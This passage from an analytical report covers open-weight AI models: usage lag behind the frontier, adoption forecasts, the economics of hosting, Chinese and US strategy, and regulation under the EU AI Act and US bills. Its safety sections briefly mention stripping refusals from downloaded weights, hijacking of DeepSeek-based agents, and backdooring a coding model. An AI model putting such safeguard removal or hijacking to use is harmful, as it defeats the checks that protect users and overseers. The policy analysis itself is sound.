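| Best closed model | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole platform | 100% | | 6.2 |

The average token comes from a model 6.2 months behind the frontier, although the best open-weight model is only four months behind. Open-weight models account for 80% of tokens, and most of those tokens come from models at a capability level that closed models passed nine months ago.

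If the cheap model grows to 75% of tokens, with 15% for the best open-weight model and 10% for the closed one, the open-weight share rises to 90% and the usage-weighted lag lengthens to 7.4 months, even though no model has become worse. The open-weight share can therefore rise while average use moves further from the frontier.

A fall in the best closed model's share would not mean that frontier capability was being used less, because the model could still be processing more text than before.

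Weighting by spending instead of tokens cuts the original platform's lag from 6.2 months to 2.8, if the cheap model costs $0.05 per million tokens, the best open-weight model $0.40 and the closed model $0.50. The token-weighted figure is closer to the lag for the average request. The spending-weighted figure gives more weight to work that customers consider worth paying for, so it is the better rough guide to demanding use.

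OpenRouter could calculate both versions for its own traffic if it had comparable capability scores for the main models. The token version would give too much weight to agents, which send the same text repeatedly. Neither would cover use on private servers.

### Forecasting wide use

The steps also suggest a way to estimate when a capability will be in wide use through open-weight models. The forecaster starts from the date a closed model first has it and adds three delays:

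date of wide use = date of closed release + release lag + hosting delay + adoption time

Release lag is the time from a frontier model's release until an open-weight model matches its capability. Hosting delay is the time from then until customers can rent the open-weight model. Adoption time runs from that point until use reaches a stated level, such as 10% of firms. A forecast that doesn't state the level is useless because no result could prove it wrong.

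Take a capability that first appears in a closed model on 1 March 2027. The ranges below are illustrative, in months.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Hosting delay | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adoption time | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Date of wide use | August 2027 | December 2027 | November 2028 |

The release lags match Epoch AI's recent estimates, which differ by type of capability, so a forecaster should use the lag for the capability in question rather than the general average. Hosting delays seem to be short for prominent models. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch. If the release lag is measured to the date the weights are published, it already includes those 11 days, and they should not be added again.

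Adoption time is mostly guesswork, and it accounts for 11 of the 15 months between the fast and slow totals. On OpenRouter, Xiaomi's model reached more than a quarter of open-weight tokens within about a month, but much of the early interest in a new model comes from people just trying it out. Tunguz (2025) found that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month, and Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Users who leave may well keep using the same capability in a newer model, so the forecast should track the type of task rather than the use of one model.

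Adding the shortest delays together and the longest delays together also makes the range too wide if the delays are independent. solresol gets 14 to 28 months for a gaming computer by adding 4 to 8 months for open weights and 10 to 20 for the move to a consumer card. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two delays are independent, the total has a 90% chance of falling between 16 and 26 months. The range would be wider if the delays were linked, for example by a chip shortage that slowed both stages.

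Adding the delays for each stage overstates the total when the stages overlap. A developer can train a small model on a closed model's outputs without first waiting for a giant open-weight model. This may partly explain why Epoch's measured delay for a consumer graphics card, 6 to 12 months, is so much shorter than solresol's total.

The forecast also depends on its starting date. solresol treats Claude Mythos as a specialised system whose abilities would reach general models around the end of 2026, so he expects an equivalent on consumer graphics cards in 2028 or 2029. But Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. Counting his range of lags from June instead gives August 2027 to October 2028.

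Release lags don't necessarily follow a trend either. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the lag on the Artificial Analysis index to predict the day an open model would reach the frontier. Three days before that date, Hugging Face's November report still put open-weight models two to five months behind the frontier.

A capability can also become common without any open-weight model. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, customers got cheap access to it with no release lag or hosting delay. For most purposes, forecasters should also calculate the date for cheap closed models and use the earlier of the two. The open-weight date still matters for people who cannot use a closed service or do not want its restrictions.

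Some capabilities may never be widely used, however cheap they become, because few people have tasks that need them. For example, Pateder noticed no improvement from Fable 5 when he used it to order a burrito bowl.

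## What the shares mean for competition between firms and countries

The developer of a widely used open-weight model may earn nothing from that use, because customers pay the company that supplies the computing. The firms and countries whose models process the most tokens are therefore often not the ones that earn the most revenue.

### Who gets paid

Suppose a firm buys $100 of credit on OpenRouter and spends it on a DeepSeek model. OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee in November 2025 (Nagle and Yue, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, 2025), so the firm pays $105.50. The $100 goes to whichever host answers the requests, so DeepSeek earns money only if it is the host. The host spends part of the $100 on electricity and on chips, which it buys from a maker such as Nvidia or rents from a cloud company.

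Hosts of the same open-weight model also compete with one another. In 2025, 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings from three companies, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue find that open-weight models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is weak (−0.23).

Anthropic shows how much a closed developer can earn from a small share of tokens. In *The AI 'death zone' is here*, an investor's opinion piece for Fortune, Minevich (2026) says Anthropic has about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. By these figures, an average Anthropic token cost 7.3 times as much as an average token from other developers.

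Chip makers earn money whichever model people use most. Moonshot AI had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, and Nvidia took in that much about every eight hours in the quarter that ended in April. Both figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), which compares how share prices moved after two prominent Chinese releases.

| Company | Main business | After DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | After Kimi K3, July 2026 |
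|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | Search, advertising, cloud | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | AI models | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | AI models | not yet listed | −35.1% |

After R1, investors worried that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. So far they have been wrong, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year. Kimi K3 mostly hurt other Chinese developers that depend on selling models. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops models but has a cloud business and millions of existing customers, barely moved.

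Taboga concludes that open weights move profits along the supply chain instead of eliminating them. Share price movements alone are weak evidence for this, because each was measured over only a few days, and the K3 period included a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Stronger evidence comes from Moonshot, which had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

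Customers also pay for things that published weights do not include, such as the software around the model, current information, guaranteed reliability and a supplier bound by contract. In Interconnects, Lambert expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. He thinks the total value created around open models will be larger still, but that a great many companies will share it.

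### Why buyers pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter between May and September 2025, before open-weight models accounted for most of its traffic. Open-weight models made up 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on the GPQA science test and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

Some popular closed models scored lower on benchmarks and cost more than an open-weight alternative. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was still used far more.

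To measure the general pattern, Nagle and Yue fit this equation to each model's use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = *β*₁ log(price) + *β*₂ (benchmark scores) + *β*₃ (open) + error

Their estimates of *β*₃ run from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since *e*^−1.0 is 0.37 and *e*^−2.1 is 0.12, an open-weight model was used 63% to 88% less than a closed model with the same price and benchmark scores. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect loses statistical significance when the equation allows benchmark scores to matter more for one type of model than the other.

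Nagle and Yue also calculate that customers would have saved 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter by replacing every closed model that had a cheaper and higher-scoring open-weight rival. The range reflects different ways of choosing the replacement. Applying the middle estimate to the whole market, which they put at $35 billion for 2025, gives savings of $24.8 billion. That figure is very speculative, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. Customers could also have saved part of this by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

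The paper lists possible reasons for staying with closed models, but its data cannot distinguish between them. Some are sound, such as the cost of switching or wanting a supplier that is legally liable, but others are mistaken. For example, in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle says some companies fear that an open model will make their private data public, although they can run it on their own servers.

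The cost of mistakes explains the puzzle better than token counts do. Even if an open-weight model used twice as many tokens for the same job, it would still have cost 75% less at the 2025 prices. At OpenRouter's average prices in November 2026, a typical agent conversation costs about $4.60 with a closed model and $0.50 with an open-weight one. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, about four extra minutes of fixing errors cancel that saving.

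Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter has since grown from 4% to about a quarter. The growth more likely came from the models becoming reliable enough for work that benchmarks had measured poorly than from brand loyalty and misconceptions disappearing that quickly.

### Do open weights cap closed models' prices?

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even if nobody switches, because customers could switch. The argument can be written as a limit on the closed model's price:

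*p*ᶜ ≤ *p*ᵒ + (*v*ᶜ − *v*ᵒ) + *s*

Here *p*ᶜ and *p*ᵒ are the prices of a job on the closed and open-weight models, *v*ᶜ and *v*ᵒ are what each result is worth to the customer, and *s* is the cost of switching. Suppose the open-weight model charges $1, the closed model's result is worth $6 more, and switching costs $2. The closed developer can then charge up to $9. That limit falls to $6 if a new open-weight release halves the difference in value, and rises again if the closed developer then releases a better model.

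Open-weight models can cap prices even if, as is often argued, buyers pay for the newest capability. They limit prices more for capabilities they already have than for those they lack.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds roughly this pattern in 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but flagship prices followed no clear trend. The flagship result is partly due to Du's definition of a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the group, so its lower price isn't counted in the flagship trend.

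OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI made the deepest cut to Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and did not cut the price of Sol, its strongest. The formula predicts this pattern if Chinese open-weight models compete closely with Luna but not with Sol, although OpenAI may also have cut Luna's price because the model had become cheaper to run.

Prices for frontier models have fallen slowly. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens, 27 times as much as DeepSeek R1. Eighteen months later, Claude Fable 5 cost $10. Moonshot charged more once it had a model near the frontier. Taboga reports that running the Artificial Analysis index on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, which was 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as on Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI.

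The paper version of *State of AI* argues that closed developers keep pricing power because models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheaper models are usually weaker, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run.

### China's strategy

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the most detailed case that open weights strengthen China. It was published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The paper starts from a large difference in spending. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly to build AI infrastructure, while one estimate puts investment by China's main cloud providers at under $40 billion. A broader estimate puts all AI investment in China at up to $98 billion. Chinese developers could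 not win by building the biggest models, so they competed for users instead.

Luong describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a developer publishes a model, other firms adapt it, and their improvements help the next generation of models, which attracts more users. ByteDance, for example, built a video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face with more than 3 billion parameters.

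In the physical loop, cheap open-weight models let manufacturers use AI in production, the machines generate data that nobody could collect from the internet, and the data help to train better industrial models. One factory in Guangdong used camera data to improve its quality inspection, which reduced repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Luong argues that American export controls do little to slow this loop, because small models do not need the most advanced chips.

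The digital loop benefits developers outside China as well. American developers can read the same papers and adapt the same weights, and Luong notes that designs DeepSeek popularized are now standard everywhere.

A factory that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data, so the data it generates improves Alibaba's next model only if someone arranges to share it. Beijing has set up a national data registry and lets companies count data as an asset, but strict data laws limit sharing, and a co-founder of Z.AI has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The factory could also have used an American open-weight model, so China's advantage here comes mainly from having so many factories.

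Sources disagree about how much the state pays for this. Luong describes sustained support, including electricity discounts of up to 50% for data centres in some provinces and subsidies for companies that use AI. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, says money for open-source development has not materialised. Both accounts may be right, since cheap electricity and subsidised customers help developers without paying for training. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks outsiders probably cannot work out how much Chinese developers depend on the state.

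### Influence without control

In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe open models as a source of soft power, a country's ability to get its way through attraction instead of force. They point out that both the American and Chinese governments' AI plans call for open models, which is a change of direction for the United States. They recommend more support for American open models, adjusted export controls and incentives for permissive licences.

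Chinese leaders also present openness as a gift to other countries. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Downloads probably do not bring China much power. China earns nothing when a foreign company runs a downloaded model and, unlike the provider of a closed service, it cannot raise the price or cut the company off. The hardware is often American. When a host in Virginia runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, most of the money stays in the United States. Taboga warns that this could change if Chinese chip makers became serious competitors.

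The remaining influence is slower and harder to measure. Developers get used to a family of models and build tools for it, which makes its next version the easy choice. Luong fears that the United States could lose the ability to set technical standards. People who download a model's weights also get its built-in treatment of political topics, though they can retrain the model.

### Building on foreign models

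Among American companies, Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service because it is cheap and good enough, as Luong reports, and the startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. In August, when Kulp (2026) interviewed one of its executives for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, the software company SmartBear was still testing whether to send some of its work to open-weight models. An engineer at the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that clients often ask about such models but do not yet use them "at scale".

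According to a much-quoted estimate, 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models. Luong calls the estimate rough and attributes it to a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It is one investor's impression, not a survey result. Ramp's figure, that 6.1% of American businesses paying for AI also paid a model-serving platform, covers a different group but is based on actual payments.

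New models can attract many users who are only trying them out. ifeng's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, says that daily tokens for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on Vercel rose about 27-fold in the week after its release, while the number of customers rose about 80-fold. Average use per customer therefore fell to about a third of its initial level.

Evidence from regulated industries is mixed. Kulp finds open-weight models more popular there than elsewhere, but ifeng reports that Claude and ChatGPT still lead on LaunchLemonade, a platform that serves such industries. A bank has a strong reason to download a model if it has its own servers, but much less reason to choose an open-weight model if it buys through a platform.

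Public institutions build on Chinese models too. AI Singapore, a national programme, based one version of SEA-LION, its language model for Southeast Asia, on Qwen3-32B. A university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Qwen2.5-32B.

These projects can keep using the Alibaba model they have, but they depend on Alibaba for the next one. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, SEA-LION would keep working but gradually fall behind. Its makers could switch to another base model, though they would have to repeat their training and tests. They are still less dependent than they would be if they relied on a foreign company's service, and they become less dependent if several countries publish good base models.

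### American and European responses

American companies have responded partly by publishing their own open-weight models. OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Google publishes the Gemma family, and Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, some with their training data. Their motives differ. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run models of any kind. OpenAI and Google make money from closed models and have kept their strongest ones private.

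Taboga sees a parallel with the 1990s, when established software companies at first treated free software as a threat and later built businesses on it. Microsoft, for example, now sells Linux through its cloud service. The parallel is imperfect because volunteers wrote much of that software, while an open-weight model usually comes from one company that paid a great deal to train it and can stop releasing new ones at any time.

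Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) finds that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia still trail Chinese ones in coding, agentic work and general benchmarks. Minevich wants the government to encourage better American models through its purchasing, and opposes a ban on Chinese ones as "a tariff on your own developers". In July 2026, Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, made a similar case against blanket bans in an open letter.

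Europe's position is weaker, since developers have largely stopped using Mistral's models. European firms can still avoid depending on foreign services by running American or Chinese weights on their own servers. This protects their data and their access to the current model, but gives them no influence over what the next one can do.

### Can Chinese developers keep giving their best models away?

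In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of publishing model weights cover less than half of the costs. They conclude that developers release models for longer-term gains. But they infer those gains from the fact that developers keep releasing models, so the result cannot show whether developers will ever receive them.

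In spring 2026, several Chinese developers seemed to be giving up on open weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni closed, and Z.AI did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk blamed a shortage of money, noting that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.AI but around $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It expected the leading Chinese companies to keep their best models closed and openly release mainly smaller or weaker ones.

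That forecast did not hold for long. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro, as Lv reports in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026).

Some developers now publish weights but charge for heavy commercial use. Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of Kimi K3 to buy a licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Goldman Sachs has suggested that Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models (Dina, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, 2026). In September, *免费的代价* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, described open licences as a tool that Z.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax use to collect fees abroad.

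In late November 2026, OpenRouter's customers spent about $10 million a week on open-weight models. If every host paid developers a fifth of that in such fees, developers would together receive roughly $100 million a year, a third of Moonshot's annual revenue in June. The whole market is much larger, so the fees could reach billions of dollars, but only if developers can collect them. They could easily bill a big cloud company, but it would be very hard to find a firm that runs the model on its own servers.

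The government could also limit releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's July speech also called for security and control, and that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, approval to offer a model as a service no longer covers publishing its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but the policy makes it easier to keep a particular model closed.

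Large companies such as Alibaba can afford to keep publishing strong models, since a popular model may bring customers to their other businesses. Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax depend much more on investors and on selling their models, so they are the most likely to add fees or hold back their best weights. Delaying publication would be an easy compromise. If Moonshot sold each new model as a service for six months before publishing the weights, it would still count as an open-weight developer, but anyone waiting for the weights would be six months further behind the frontier.

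## What widespread open weights mean for regulation and safety

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used a rarely invoked authority to send Anthropic a suspension order, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Such an order can take effect within hours because a closed model runs only on computers that its developer and a few partners control. It would achieve very little for an open-weight model. If Commerce ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw Kimi K3 and Moonshot obeyed, everyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

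### What changes once weights are public

Hugging Face can delete a model's repository, but not the copies people have already downloaded, and one remaining copy is enough to restore the model anywhere. Those copies also keep any flaws the model had. When the developer of a closed model discovers that it gives dangerous answers, they can correct it for every customer the same day. An open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and those who find the flaw useful have no reason to.

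Monitoring also becomes much harder. The developer of a closed model sees every request to its service, so it can notice when a customer is preparing an attack and close the account. When many hosts offer the same model, each sees only its own customers' requests, and a customer banned by one host can move to another. When someone runs the model on a private server, no outsider sees the requests. People who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals, or use a version with the refusals already removed.

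In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate, at least for models too large to run on ordinary machines.

Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to test a model before release. But this isn't evidence that a model is dangerous, because it is equally true of harmless models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small search model with over a billion downloads.

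### The lag as time to prepare

If open-weight models match the closed frontier in hacking after four to seven months, as AISI estimates, defenders have that long to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Whether that is enough depends on how fast they work:

exposure = *F* − (*H* + *L*)

Here *F* is the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, *L* is the capability lag, and *H* is any head start defenders get before the closed model's public release. If the result is zero or less, defenders finish in time.

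Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public in June, so those organisations had a head start of about two months. Adding AISI's range gives a total of six to nine months. The repair times below are invented.

| System | Time to repair | Exposure after 6 months' preparation | Exposure after 9 months' preparation |
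|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 month | none | none |
| A company's internal software | 8 months | 2 months | none |
| Hospital or factory equipment | 36 months | 30 months | 27 months |

A few months' difference in the lag hardly matters for the hospital, which would benefit more from a faster way to replace or isolate old equipment.

Defenders also start at different times. The organisations that Anthropic selected could begin in April. A small water company without access had to wait until June, and one that cannot use closed models can start only when the open-weight equivalent appears, at the same time as attackers. A developer may have had the capability internally for months before any of these dates, but that time only helps if the developer uses it for defence.

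Attacks also occur during the months of preparation. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and that most of the AI they use is closed. Developers of closed models can detect and ban such users, but evidently do not catch all of them.

Nobody knows in advance when the period will end, because evaluators can measure a lag only after the open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and halved the gap in general capability. Defenders should therefore plan for a period at the short end of the range, or even shorter.

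The length of the lag and its usefulness for preparation both depend on the type of danger. The cyber estimates come from repeated tests by government institutes. For biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models did, but this measures refusals and doesn't show how many months the lag is. Preparation in biology is also slower. Four months is a long time for a browser team but very little for developing a vaccine, and biological preparation also includes building up stocks of protective equipment and getting companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers.

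However, a model provides less of what an attacker needs for a biological attack than for hacking, because a biological attack also requires materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is probably harder for others to undo than a trained refusal.

The argument that the lag gives defenders time to prepare is sound for software that somebody maintains. I would not extend it to biology without separate estimates of the lag and the time defenders need.

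### A few capable users are enough

Usage share is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an open-weight model has 10 million ordinary users, and 20 groups are able and willing to use it for a serious attack. If the model gains another 10 million ordinary users, the risk from those groups stays about the same, because they already had the model and chose it for what it can do.

Everyday harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If a model gives one user in 10,000 a piece of seriously insecure code each month, growth from 10 million to 20 million users raises the number of cases from 1,000 to 2,000 a month.

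The most dangerous open-weight model may not be a popular one, so a regulator who watches only the top of the usage rankings could miss it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open-weight models available, but its developer, Z.AI, had only about a fifth of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter.

Popularity makes some misuse easier because a popular model attracts more hosts, better software and more versions modified to remove refusals. This matters most for common crimes such as fraud, which many people would commit if it took less skill. Well-resourced groups benefit least because they can do their own engineering.

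Usage share is much more informative about dependence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processes a third of OpenRouter's tokens for writing software. If attackers found a reliable way to make it insert a weakness into programs, they could reach many companies at once. Customers can switch between dozens of hosts if one fails or raises its prices, but a flaw in the weights would be present at every host.

### Where rules can act

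In the earlier example, an insurance company in São Paulo drafts letters with a Chinese model on a server in Virginia. A government could regulate any of five participants in this arrangement.

| Participant | What a rule could require | Who has direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, in China | Testing before release, or no release | China |
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Removal of files, warnings, download records | United States |
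| Host, in Virginia | Customer checks, incident reports, refusal to offer a model | United States |
| Deploying firm, the insurer | Testing for the task, human review, data protection | Brazil |
| User, such as an employee | Penalties for fraud or hacking | Brazil, and often the victim's country |

The United States has no direct authority over the developer, but it could keep the model off American repositories and hosts. The insurer could still rent from a host in another country, and anyone could download the files from ModelScope. Such a rule would most affect models like Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting hardware, and would barely affect models that can run on a laptop.

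Rules against everyday harm usually work best when they apply to the firm that deploys the model. The insurer knows whether it uses the model to write birthday greetings or to reject claims, but the developer in China cannot know, and the host may not either. A rule that a person must review rejected claims works whichever country the model comes from, and it still works if the insurer changes models.

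Rules for firms that deploy models do not prevent catastrophic misuse, because people who intend it will not follow them. The remaining options are to test models before their weights are published, limit large-scale computing, and build defences that do not depend on controlling the model.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

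Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties. A model qualifies if its provider publishes the weights, along with information about the architecture and use, under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. A Qwen model under Apache 2.0 should qualify. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because Moonshot makes large commercial users buy a licence.

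The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". Under the Act, models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose this risk, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Providers must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

A common approximation for training computation is

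*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters each token passes through and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The model underneath R1 would therefore not trigger the presumption. Newer Chinese flagships are much larger and some may well exceed it, but a threshold based on computation will tend to miss the efficient models that Chinese developers are good at building.

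A firm that adapts someone else's model can also become its provider. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, this normally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Very few derivatives on Hugging Face would meet that threshold.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This is a serious power over closed models, but once a model's weights have been published, a withdrawal or recall can do little more than stop official distribution.

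### Would the American bills reach Chinese models?

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. Its July text gives the clearest view of how a federal bill might treat open weights, though Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. The July text covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", so publishing weights counts. A developer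 that releases the weights of a previously closed model may also have to reassess the model's risks.

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the developer's size. Revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, report serious incidents |
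| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

Moonshot's annual revenue was about $300 million in June, which would put it far below the top tier. So it could publish one of the world's most capable open-weight models without the independent assessment that OpenAI would need for a closed one. California's existing law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, uses the same 10^26 threshold and defines a large developer by annual revenue over $500 million, so Moonshot would not count as large there either.

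The July text also let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, the regulator would need to lower them instead.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order, but an American court would struggle to collect from a company without assets in the United States. The emergency orders apply to a developer's own development, deployment and internal use. The July summary describes no equivalent order for a host that only runs someone else's model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. That is long enough to repair a closed service, but it makes no difference to weights that people have already copied.

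The legal status of firms that adapt models is also unclear. The definition of a frontier model counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so an American startup that fine-tunes a very large Chinese model for a few thousand dollars could arguably become a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule avoids this problem, and an American bill could easily adopt a similar rule.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law and promises emergency powers against models that pose an immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,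 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Neither approach works well on a developer in China. American evaluators can work in Anthropic's offices but not in DeepSeek's. An approval requirement could affect a Chinese open-weight model only if the law also barred American repositories and hosts from carrying unapproved models. Without such a ban, both bills would mostly bind American developers.

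Most of SAFE's measures would also not start until 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the proposal's biggest problem. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, they would match the frontier models available at enactment 11 to 14 months before those measures started.

In their August letter, Schiff and his co-signatories warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models encourage companies to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. A stable licensing system would be more predictable than the orders they were criticising, but it would also push buyers towards Chinese models if approval took months.

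### Measures against Chinese models

Existing bans are mostly about data. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that several US federal agencies and state governments forbade employees to use DeepSeek on official devices, and that Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan adopted similar policies. Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, alleging illegal transfers of personal data. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it processes personal data in China.

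That reason does not apply when DeepSeek's weights run on an American server. Amazon, which offers a version of R1 through its cloud service, told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' inputs or outputs with model developers. A government that wants to ban the weights as well needs a different reason, such as how easily attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI's better results for GLM-5.2 suggest that such a rule should depend on tests of each model rather than on the country it comes from.

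The Trump administration has considered going further. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, and that officials later discussed procurement limits and security warnings. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by October, no listing had followed the recent complaints about distillation.

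According to the article on the administration's options, adding the laboratories to the Entity List would effectively block American access to their technology. This seems overstated for open weights, because the list restricts exports to a listed company, and a firm that runs a downloaded model sends its developer nothing. A listing would still worry some hosts and their lawyers. The Commerce Department has a more direct power over technology from "foreign adversaries", which it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could use that power against American hosts of the models, but it could not reach every downloaded copy.

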